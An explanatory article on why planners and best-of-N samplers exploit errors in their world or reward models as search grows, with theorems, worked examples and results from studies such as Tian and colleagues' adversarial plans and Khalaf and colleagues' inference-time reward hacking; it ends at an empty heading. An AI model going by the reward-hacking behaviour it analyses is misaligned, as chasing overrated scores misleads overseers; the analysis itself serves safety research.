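# Why a planner can find errors after release that the same planner missed in testing

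## Why test a planner by letting it search for errors in its own world model?

Some AI systems choose their actions by planning. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, a world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner picks the one with the best predicted result for the system to carry out. The world model is a program, either written by engineers or learned from data. Engineers use this arrangement to control robots and vehicles, and some researchers want to base safety proofs for far more capable AI systems on it.

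No world model is accurate in every situation, and the planner relies entirely on its model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan will succeed, the planner may choose that plan because of the mistake. Developers can look for such mistakes before release by running the planner, carrying out its plans where failure does little harm, such as in a simulator, and comparing the outcomes with the predictions. They have reason to test this way, and not just on a random sample of situations, because a planner's search can lead it to the model's mistakes and because a proof about a model establishes little when the model is wrong.

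### A robot and a wall

Suppose a wall with one door divides a floor into two rooms. A robot stands in the left room, and its goal is a spot straight across in the right room. A plan is a list of 25 moves. The world model predicts where the robot will stand after the last move. The plan's predicted distance is the distance from that position to the goal, and its true distance is how far the robot is from the goal after making the moves on the real floor.

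One of the plans that the planner scores leads through the door, and the model correctly predicts that the robot will stop 20 centimetres short of the goal. Another leads into a corner of the wall that hardly appears in the model's training data. The model predicts that the robot will pass through the wall there and stop exactly on the goal, but the robot would actually get stuck three metres away. The planner picks the second plan because its predicted distance from the goal is smaller.

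The corner is a model error, a place where the prediction differs from what would happen. A planner exploits the error when it picks a plan because the model wrongly rates it as good or safe, though "exploits" doesn't imply intent. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) call such a plan adversarial when the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it does not. They take the word from research on image classifiers, where an optimiser can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks that the classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. One of their test tasks closely resembles the example, with two rooms, a door and a goal on the far side. Their learned model predicts features of the image that a camera would record, and the planner minimises the distance between those features and the features of a picture of the goal.

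Most model errors do no harm, because they affect plans that the planner would reject anyway. The dangerous errors make a bad plan look excellent. A plan can rank first because it is good or, as Tian and colleagues point out, because the model underestimates its cost, and the planner cannot tell which.

### How the search works

Even with only ten possible moves at each of 25 steps, there are 10²⁵ plans, so no planner scores them all. One widely used shortcut is the cross-entropy method. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) describes it as a two-phase loop that draws a random sample, then uses the results to change how it draws the next one. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the version used for planning in a learned model.

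1. Start with a broad bell-shaped distribution over action sequences, so that the first plans are close to random.
2. Draw a batch of plans from the distribution.
3. Run each plan through the world model, one step at a time, and compute the predicted cost of the place where it ends.
4. Keep the few plans with the lowest predicted cost.
5. Refit the distribution: move its centre to the average of the plans kept, and set its spread to theirs.
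6. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return the centre of the distribution as the plan.

A planner's search budget is the computing it is allowed for a decision, and one measure of it is the number of plans scored. Tian and colleagues ran planners that draw 300 plans a round, keep 30 and stop after 30 rounds, so they score 9,000 plans for each problem. The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) also draws 300 plans a round, but it keeps 10 and stops after 15 rounds, so it scores 4,500. It then carries out only the first action of the best plan.

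A toy problem in the tutorial shows how fast the search narrows. The task is to guess a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, using only the number of matching digits as feedback. De Boer and colleagues drew 50 guesses a round and kept the best tenth. The lowest score in that tenth was seven matches in the first round, nine in the second and ten in the third, by which point the distribution had collapsed onto the right answer.

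On the robot's floor, most of the first-round plans end in the left room. By chance, a few head for the door and a few for the faulty corner. The refit moves the distribution towards whichever group the model scores better, and the next round samples more densely there. Nothing in the loop checks the plans against the real floor, so the search will converge on the faulty corner as efficiently as on the door.

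The inventor of the cross-entropy method first devised it to estimate the probability of rare events. One of the tutorial's examples, about path lengths in a small network, involves an event with a probability of about 1.3 in 100,000. Plain random sampling needed 100 million draws and well over an hour and a half of computing to estimate that probability to within about 3 percent. The cross-entropy method reached similar accuracy in about three seconds. Likewise, a few thousand random trials will probably miss a model error that affects one plan in 100,000. A planner can still find the error by moving toward higher-scoring plans, provided that the plans around it also score somewhat better than average.

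### Proofs that depend on the model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative to relying on tests, called guaranteed safe AI, which depends most on world models. They argue that testers can always miss a serious failure. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, they note, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system or its output against the specification and either proves that it complies or, failing that, bounds the probability of a violation. The output is used only if the verifier approves it.

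The specification might be that the robot never hits the wall. The verifier proves that under a given plan the modelled robot never hits the modelled wall. Even if the proof is correct, the real robot can still crash, because the proof is about the model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which deals with AI agents in physical settings, likewise says that a program formally verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely when an action's real effect differs from the modelled one.

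The verifier also selects for errors in the model. Suppose a hundred shortcuts lead through the wall, all of them unsafe, and the model predicts a collision for 99. The verifier rejects those 99 and passes the one the model is wrong about. If that shortcut has a low predicted cost, the planner will pick it.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee is relative to the model, and they show how to discount it for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps within the model, then the policy should be safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps and 37 percent over 1,000. An error rate measured on randomly chosen situations is the wrong ε for this formula, because the planner chooses steps with low predicted scores, and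 the score is lowest where the model errs in the plan's favour.

Critics of the proposal mainly doubt that anyone can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully stated rules, they say, and biology, human behaviour and economies have no complete set of rules. Even with complete rules, a proof would require accurate data about the starting conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already use formal verification on parts of their systems, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. On this view, proofs can cover at most a rough approximation of the world over a short period.

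Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and give several answers. A model can represent uncertainty, for example by allowing a set of behaviours for each person, and the verifier must then show that the plan is safe under all of them. They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Their third answer is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. For deployment, they suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over.

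The first answer is the strongest, but a model that allows for everything that might happen will also rule out most useful plans. The two camps disagree about how often engineers can make a model cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful. The argument from dangerous AI shows that an accurate model could exist, but not that the model in a particular proof is accurate where the planner acts.

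*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but calls them challenging to construct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme along these lines, backed by £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple, its director at the time, attributed this to the speed of AI progress in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for training specialised models now goes to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also reports that timely international agreement on verified gates for powerful AI looks less likely, and that cybersecurity comes first. The guarantees remain "relative to a formal model". Ammann writes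 that as AI does more of the proving, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully.

### Accuracy where the planner goes

An audit of a world model cannot cover every situation, but the model only has to be accurate in the situations the planner's choices lead to. For example, the robot's model can be very inaccurate about a cupboard that the robot never enters. Running the planner is the direct way to find out which situations its choices lead to.

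Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply the theory behind this idea. They first analyse the ordinary procedure: collect data from some fixed source, such as an expert's demonstrations, fit a model to the data, and plan in the model to obtain a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Write π̂ for this policy and π′ for any rival. They prove that

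J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε_model

J is the true long-run cost of a policy, ε_plan is how far π̂ falls short of π′ inside the model, ε_model is the model's average prediction error on the training distribution, and H is a scaling factor that grows as costs further in the future count for more. The two c terms are what matter for testing. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio of how often the policy visits it to how often it appears in the training distribution, and c is the largest of these ratios.

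Suppose the faulty corner makes up 0.1 percent of the robot's training data, and the planner's policy spends 10 percent of its time there. Then c for that policy is at least 100, and a model with an average error of 0.001 on the data may have an average error as high as 0.1 on the steps the robot takes. Ross and Bagnell expect something close to this worst case in practice, because the model can badly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and the planner favors policies with low predicted costs. They also show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the damage is as large as the formula allows.

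The remedy is to gather data under the planner's own policy. In each round, half of the new data comes from the original source and half from running the current policy on the real system. The method then refits the model to all the data collected so far and plans again. The bound for this procedure does not contain c_π̂, so the mismatch between the data and the planner's own behaviour no longer multiplies the model's error. Either the procedure finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits the collected data well and the engineers know they need a better class. The ordinary procedure gives no such warning, because its model can fit the training data closely and still produce a policy that fails.

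Ross and Bagnell tried both procedures on learning to hover a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. They ran the task with and without a delay in the controls, using three different sources of initial data. The iterative procedure ended with good control from all three sources, while the ordinary one did so from only one source in each condition. They also tested an older method that used expert data in the first round and only data from its own policy afterwards. It improved for a while and then stalled. A planner's own runs collect no data on the places it currently avoids, including those it avoids only because its model is wrong about them.

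The theorem concerns learning a model and does not directly cover certifying one, but its argument also applies to certification. If developers measure the model's error along the planner's own path, the ratio c for that planner is one, and the measured error is the relevant one. The proof's guarantee covers the best policy of all the rounds, or a random mixture of them, and extends to the last policy only under an extra condition. Each repair to the model changes the planner's choices, so developers need to test the planner again after each repair.

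### What a clean run takes for granted

To test a planner before release, developers run it on a set of problems with the code and weights they intend to deploy, carry out its plans, and compare predicted with true cost. Tian and colleagues do this in a simulator, on 148 problems for the task with the wall, and they carry out the current plan after every round of the search as well as at the end. They suggest starting with about 50 problems. Using this test, they found frequent failures in several released systems.

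Letting a planner look for errors in its own world model is a form of falsification, the search for a case that shows a model or a safety claim to be wrong. One adversarial plan can refute the claim that the model is reliable wherever the planner goes, but a run that finds none does not prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and place automated searches for failing inputs at levels 4 and 5. They want level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee, and at level 8 the verifier can calculate how much of the space of possible states it has not covered. A pre-release run is closer to levels 4 and 5, because by itself it doesn't provide that figure.

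Treating a clean run as evidence about the released system assumes that the search before release covers the search after it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any empirical test relies on test inputs resembling the inputs in use. A car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under the same conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them. For a planner, the ratio in Ross and Bagnell's bound becomes how often the released planner visits a situation divided by how often the tested one did. This ratio has no upper limit for situations the test never reached.

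The ratio can be large even when the code and weights are identical, because they do not determine which plans the planner scores. A planner's search reach is the full set of plans and situations it comes to evaluate, and five things can widen it after release. More computation per decision lets the planner score more plans and refine them for longer. A longer horizon, meaning more steps in a plan or a longer task for an agent built on a language model, leads the search to situations that short plans never reach. Learning after release changes the model, the planner or both, which changes which plans score well. New goals, users and surroundings create problems that the developers did not test. Many copies running at once, each with its own problems and random draws, together score far more plans than a single copy could during testing.

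## If the test finds no error, how many can a larger search still find?

A pre-release test that finds no errors limits how common adversarial plans can be, to a degree that depends on how many plans the developers checked. A larger search after release can still find errors that were too rare to appear in the test. The harm these errors do depends on how the planner picks among its plans and on how large the model's rarest errors are.

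### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose developers draw N plans at random, carry out each one in a simulator, and find no adversarial plan. Let p be the unknown share of adversarial plans in the distribution they drew from. If the draws are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1−p)ᴺ. At 95 percent confidence, the developers can reject any p that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The largest p they cannot reject solves

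(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1−p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule is common in drug safety. If none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, even though its estimate can be well above the true rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to planners, because if the simulator contains the same mistake about the wall as the world model, even a million trials without an error are no evidence that the model is right about the wall.

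With a good simulator, a clean test of one million plans still allows up to three adversarial plans per million. If the released planner then scores ten billion plans from the same distribution, up to 30,000 of them could be adversarial. At 9,000 plans per decision, that is about 1.1 million decisions, or 1,100 for each of 1,000 robots. The true number may be zero, since 30,000 is only an upper limit. To bring that limit below one, the developers would have to check 30 billion plans, three times as many as the planner will score after release.

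### How often the planner picks a rare plan

The worst kind of adversarial plan has a lower predicted cost than every sound plan, so the planner picks it whenever the search draws it. If one plan in a million is of this kind and the planner draws n plans independently for each decision, it picks one in a fraction 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ of its decisions. With the same model and the same errors, that is about 0.9 percent of decisions for a search of 9,000 plans, about 59 percent for 900,000, and nearly all for nine million.

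Selection also makes each test more informative. Suppose a planner scores 9,000 plans and carries out one. If any adversarial plan of this kind would have been chosen, a good outcome shows that there were none among the 9,000. A planner that samples independently and has no failures on Tian and colleagues' 148 problems has in effect checked 1.3 million plans. If adversarial plans are equally common on every problem, that limits them to about 2.25 per million. The planner could then still fail in up to 2 percent of decisions at the tested search budget, and in up to 87 percent with 100 times that budget.

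A planner with k times the search budget fails at most k times as often on the same problems. Suppose all plans are ranked by predicted score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. The best of n independent draws has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. Multiplying the budget by k changes the density to kn·uᵏⁿ⁻¹, which is at most k times the original density at every rank. Developers can therefore show that the failure rate is below 1 percent at 100 times the tested budget by showing that it is below 0.01 percent at the tested budget, which takes about 30,000 decisions without a failure.

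### When later plans depend on earlier ones

The cross-entropy method draws only its first 300 plans independently, then draws later plans to resemble the ones that scored better. If this moves the search towards an error that affects one random plan in a million, most plans in the last round can have that error, but if the search moves elsewhere, later rounds may have almost no chance of reaching it. So 9,000 plans from this method can be far more likely than 9,000 random plans to find one error, but only about as likely as a few hundred random plans to find another.

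Adding plans to the first round helps much more than adding rounds at the end, because the distribution has usually collapsed by then. Suppose one in 1,000 first-round plans falls in a region that leads to an error. A first round of 300 plans then has a 26 percent chance of including at least one plan from that region, and a first round of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance.

The method is also less sensitive to isolated errors. In the version that returns the centre of the distribution, a single adversarial plan among the 30 the planner keeps moves the centre only a thirtieth of the way towards it, and the next round may not find that plan again.

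Only whole searches now count as independent trials for the rule of three. A test with no failures on 148 problems still puts an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2 percent of decisions at the tested budget. But the factor-of-k limit assumed independent draws, so it no longer applies to larger budgets.

### The optimizer's curse

Most model errors are matters of degree, and a search favours any plan that the model overrates, even slightly. Two decision analysts named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each plan's estimate equals its true value on average. The search chooses the plan with the highest estimate, while the best plan is the one with the highest true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's,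 and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Since the best plan's overestimate averages zero, the chosen plan's averages zero or more.

In the simplest example, every option is worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, replacing the 0.22 that Smith and Winkler originally reported. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate. If the robot's model overstates the grip of its wheels equally on every route, the ranking of routes hardly changes.

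Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the option an optimizer picks may well be the best one available, even though the optimizer overestimates how good it is. The overestimate is still a problem for a safety proof, where a plan may be approved because its predicted risk is under some limit.

In a planner, both the true values and the errors vary from plan to plan. Let V be the true value of a random plan and E the model's error about it, and assume that they are independent and normal with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_E². The planner sees only the score U = V + E. Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest score then averages m(n)·√(σ_V² + σ_E²). On average, a fraction σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²) of any plan's score is true value and the rest is error. For the chosen plan, this gives

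expected true value = m(n) · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_E²)

expected overestimate = m(n) · σ_E² / √(σ_V² + σ_E²)

With both variances equal to 1, the results are as follows.

| Plans in the search | m(n) | Predicted value | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A larger search finds better plans, but it also overestimates them by more. If developers measured an overestimate of 2.3 with a thousand plans, it would be 3.4 with a million. The overestimate grows slowly because m(n) increases only about as fast as √(2 ln n).

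The standard remedy is a Bayesian correction, in which the planner combines each score with prior knowledge about how good plans usually are. In this example, that halves every score. Choosing by the corrected scores removes the average overestimate. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. Developers can use a test to estimate the typical size of the model's errors, but not the size of errors too rare to appear in the test.

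### Thin tails and heavy tails

True value keeps rising in the table because normal distributions have thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. A plan with a score of 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, with a probability density proportional to e⁻²⁵, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10, with a density proportional to e⁻⁵⁰. The even split is far more likely, so a very high score is still good evidence of high value.

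A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation for a very high score is a single huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in many such cases, unlimited optimisation of the score brings true value back to where it started. In other cases, the errors are not severe enough to stop true value from growing without limit.

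As an example, suppose true values are still normally distributed, but the model only ever overrates plans, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/(1+x)³. Among ten plans, the largest error is typically about 1 and the highest true value about 1.5, so true value still strongly affects which plan wins. The figures are 9 and 3.2 among 1,000 plans, and 99 and 4.9 among a million. The winner of the largest search nearly always has one of the largest errors. Since errors here are independent of value, its expected true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. As the search grows, the winner's expected true value rises at first and then falls back towards zero.

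A small test may not reveal which kind of tail the errors have. Ten thousand random plans have only a 1 percent chance of including an error that affects one plan in a million, so the errors in the test could look normal even if the rare ones are huge.

Many world models produce scores with a fixed limit. For example, a robot's predicted distance from the goal can't go below zero, so no error can make a plan look infinitely good. The result of a larger search then depends on which plans fill the top of the ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this for answers from language models. More samples can keep helping, even when the scores have a heavy tail, as long as correct answers outnumber incorrect ones among the highest scores.

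On the robot's floor, suppose that one plan in 10,000 goes through the door and stops within a centimetre of the goal. One in a million is adversarial: it goes into the faulty corner, and the model predicts that it will stop exactly on the goal. A search of 10,000 plans will typically find one with a predicted distance under a centimetre, and only about 1 percent of such plans are adversarial. A search of a million will typically find one with a predicted distance under a millimetre. If only one plan in ten million is both sound and that precise, about 91 percent of the plans under a millimetre are adversarial.

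Developers could measure this directly by checking the highest-scoring plans separately from the rest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using a diagnostic to audit the top of the ranking before deployment, and says that the diagnostic requires independent verification of the truth.

### Theorems about taking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to get better answers from a language model. The language model writes N answers, a reward model predicts how good each one is, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A planner works the same way when it draws N random plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

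Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare this method with a rival policy that gives good answers. They assume that the N answers are independent and that true reward lies between 0 and a maximum R. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. A coverage number C is large if the language model rarely produces the answers that the rival would give. Once N is sufficiently larger than C, best-of-N falls short of the rival by at most a constant times

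R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

As N increases, the part with C/N shrinks because a larger search is more likely to include a good answer, but the part with √(N·ε²) grows because the search is also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues show that this growth does occur in some problems, where the shortfall is about √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

The square root comes from how rare errors contribute to the mean squared error, ε². If the reward model overrates a fraction q of answers by an amount e, those answers add q·e² to it. The worst case for a search over N answers is q near 1/N, where the errors are just common enough for the search to find one. The error e can then be as large as √(N·ε²). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε² is one in a million, e can reach 0.1 in a search over 10,000 answers, and 1, the full range of the reward, in a search over a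 million. Both cases can have the same mean squared error, so they can't be distinguished by a test that measures only the average.

These are worst cases, and a good reward model can avoid them. Huang and colleagues tried best-of-N with N = 8,192 on school mathematics questions. Relative to a single answer, the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B fell by 12 percent with the smallest of four reward models and rose by 64 percent with the largest.

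Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the point where the decline begins. They also assume independent answers, and they replace each score by its rank u, as in the density above. Their hacking threshold is the N beyond which true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. If r(u) is the true reward at rank u, the threshold satisfies

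∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only at the top, where higher scores meant lower true reward. True reward from best-of-N first rose with N and then collapsed. Even when only the top 5 percent of answers had misleading scores, a method that sometimes picked lower-scoring answers earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50.

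Khalaf and colleagues also state that true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, for any bounded true reward. That is too strong. It holds if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, but not in general. Consider a planner whose plans succeed only if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.999th. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives these success rates:

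| Plans in the search | Chance that the chosen plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent |
| 3 | 61 percent |
| 45 | 5 percent |
| 5,000 | 94 percent |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.01 percent |

Developers who tested this planner with budgets from 45 to 5,000 plans would see it improve greatly. The later collapse comes from the top 0.001 percent of plans, which their tests would seldom reach. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the best N from a sample of answers with known true rewards, but it too can't account for ranks missing from the sample.

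### Searching with more caution

A planner can use a selection rule that doesn't always pick the highest-scoring plan. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic method that draws N answers, computes a cutoff, and accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A setting, β, controls how cautious the method is. No answer becomes more than about R/β times as likely to be chosen as it was to come up in a single draw, however large N is. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, an adversarial plan that comes up once per million draws would be chosen in at most about one decision in 100,000, whether the planner scores 9,000 plans or 900,000.

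Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the shortfall has an upper limit that does not grow with N. With the best β, this limit is proportional to √(C·ε²), and they show that no method can guarantee a much smaller limit. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually have to guess.

The cap applies to good plans too. If one random plan in 1,000 reaches the goal, a tenfold cap means the planner succeeds in only about 1 percent of its decisions. A language model that already answers half of questions correctly loses much less. Even there, caution reduces the gain when the scores are reliable. In the tests with Mistral-7B, the pessimistic method turned the 12 percent loss with the smallest reward model into a 4 percent gain, but it reduced the gain with the largest one from 64 to 53 percent.

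Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They compute a separate penalty for each answer and subtract it from that answer's score. To compute the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they use its error to measure uncertainty.

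On school mathematics questions, accuracy without the penalty peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 percent and ended at 81.1 percent. On reasoning tasks unlike the network's training tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent without the penalty and from 18.5 to 11.0 percent with it. The penalty helped on both kinds of task, but less on the unfamiliar ones, where a planner would need it most.

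For the robot, a similar penalty would raise the predicted cost of routes through the corner that rarely appears in the training data, so the planner could choose a route through the door instead. But the penalty is also a learned estimate, so the planner would now favor plans whose predicted cost and penalty are both too low. Such plans should be rarer, but even if a test of the improved planner finds none, they could still make up as much as 3/N of all plans.

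### What carries over to world models

The best-of-N theorems apply most directly to a planner that draws action sequences from a fixed distribution, where ε² is the world model's mean squared error in predicting the cost of random plans. Coverage is usually a bigger problem for a planner than for a language model, whose training already makes good answers fairly common. If only one random plan in 10,000 reaches the goal, C is about 10,000 and the planner must search on the order of 10,000 plans or more. √(N·ε²) is then at least about 100 times ε, so even a small average error allows a large shortfall.

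The theorems do not cover the cross-entropy method, which avoids such enormous random searches by using draws that are not independent. The Gaussian calculation has a further weakness, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to a plan's value. A world model's errors tend to cluster where training data are scarce. Depending on the task, a search for low predicted cost may favor or avoid those regions, and only experiments with increasing search budgets can show which happens in a given planner.

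## Does more computing per decision lead planners into their models' errors?

More computing leads some planners into their models' errors, but helps others find better plans. On one navigation task, Tian and colleagues found that after a long search, their planner failed on about half of the problems it had already solved. On other tasks, the same planner had no such failures. Other groups report that larger searches succeed much more often. Differences in the task, the search budgets compared, and whether the planner could make a new plan after a bad one explain most of the disagreement.

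### An early case from 2019

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model. They warned that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors.

One of their examples is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a model on about half a million steps of ordinary operation, then searched for a 30-hour plan to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour. Their optimiser took 10,000 gradient steps, each changing every action slightly in the direction that improved the predicted result. The plan moved the valves abruptly. When they ran it in the simulator, the outcome was far from the prediction and the pressure exceeded its limit.

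The damage varied by task. Neither the gradient method nor the cross-entropy method exploited the model when balancing a pole on a cart, which takes one control. On Half-cheetah, a running figure with six joints, the gradient method exploited the model easily and the cross-entropy method did so to a lesser extent. Replanning after every action made things worse, because each search continued from the previous plan and so in effect spent more rounds on each action. The gradient method then failed completely. Boney and colleagues fixed this by penalizing plans unlike those in the training data, which also raised the cross-entropy method's average score from 10,955 to 12,967.

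### Carrying out the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues tested two newer, publicly released world models. They tested DINO-WM on Wall, the task with two rooms and a door, and LeWM on both Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom, a second navigation task. They ran the cross-entropy method with its released settings, 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, and carried out the plan after every round.

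On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39 percent after 30. When the search ran for 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28 percent. The predicted cost kept falling through round 30, while the true cost rose after round 11. The declines on the other tasks were small, from 68 to 64 percent on Cube and from 80 to 77 percent on TwoRoom.

A success rate hides some of the losses, because a search can solve new problems while it loses old ones. Tian and colleagues therefore define an adversarial rate. Among the problems that the plan from at least one round solved, it is the share that the final plan fails. On Wall, at least one round's plan solved 122 of the 148 problems, and the final plan failed 64 of those 122, or 52 percent. In all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the working plan with the failing one, the failing plan had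 the lower predicted cost, which explains why the planner switched to it.

They also carried out 50 of the plans from a single round, to compare differences in predicted cost with differences in true cost. At round 10, on average 85 percent of the difference in predicted cost between two plans was real. At round 20, only 44 percent was, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error. By then the search had removed the obviously bad plans, and selection among the rest favoured those the model overrated.

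Adding rounds hurt performance more than adding plans per round. On Wall, the planner succeeded 45 percent of the time with 900 plans in each of 30 rounds, but 28 percent of the time with 300 plans in each of 60 rounds. Neither increase produced a statistically significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, planner and task. Some use a third world model, JEPA-WM, or a second planner, MPPI, which averages all the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. In Push-T the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position, in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target, and in PointMaze it steers a ball through a maze.

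| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
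| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Push-T | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The share of solved problems lost varies by task, even with the same planner and model. DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T or PointMaze. LeWM with the same method lost 47 percent on Reacher and 7 percent on TwoRoom. The two zeros each come from about 50 solved problems, so by the rule of three the true rates could be as high as about 6 percent.

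### Why scores and action limits miss these plans

One remedy is to compute a warning score for each plan and reject the suspicious ones. Tian and colleagues tested several such scores on problems that the search had already solved. They measured each by the chance that a random adversarial plan scores as more suspicious than a random sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where guessing would score 0.5. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63. These measures fail because the search has already optimised the predicted future to look like success. The predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95 percent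 of them on Cube. In the robot example, the model predicts an ordinary picture of the robot standing at the goal, even though the plan does not lead there.

Scores based on the actions did little better, reaching at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. Tian and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent. On TwoRoom, it lowered the rate from 7 to 1 percent but also reduced success from 77 to 70 percent. On Cube, where only 3 percent of actions were out of range before clipping, the rate stayed at 16 percent. The adversarial plans on Cube consist of ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicts, so limiting individual actions cannot exclude them.

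### Mislabelled training data on Wall

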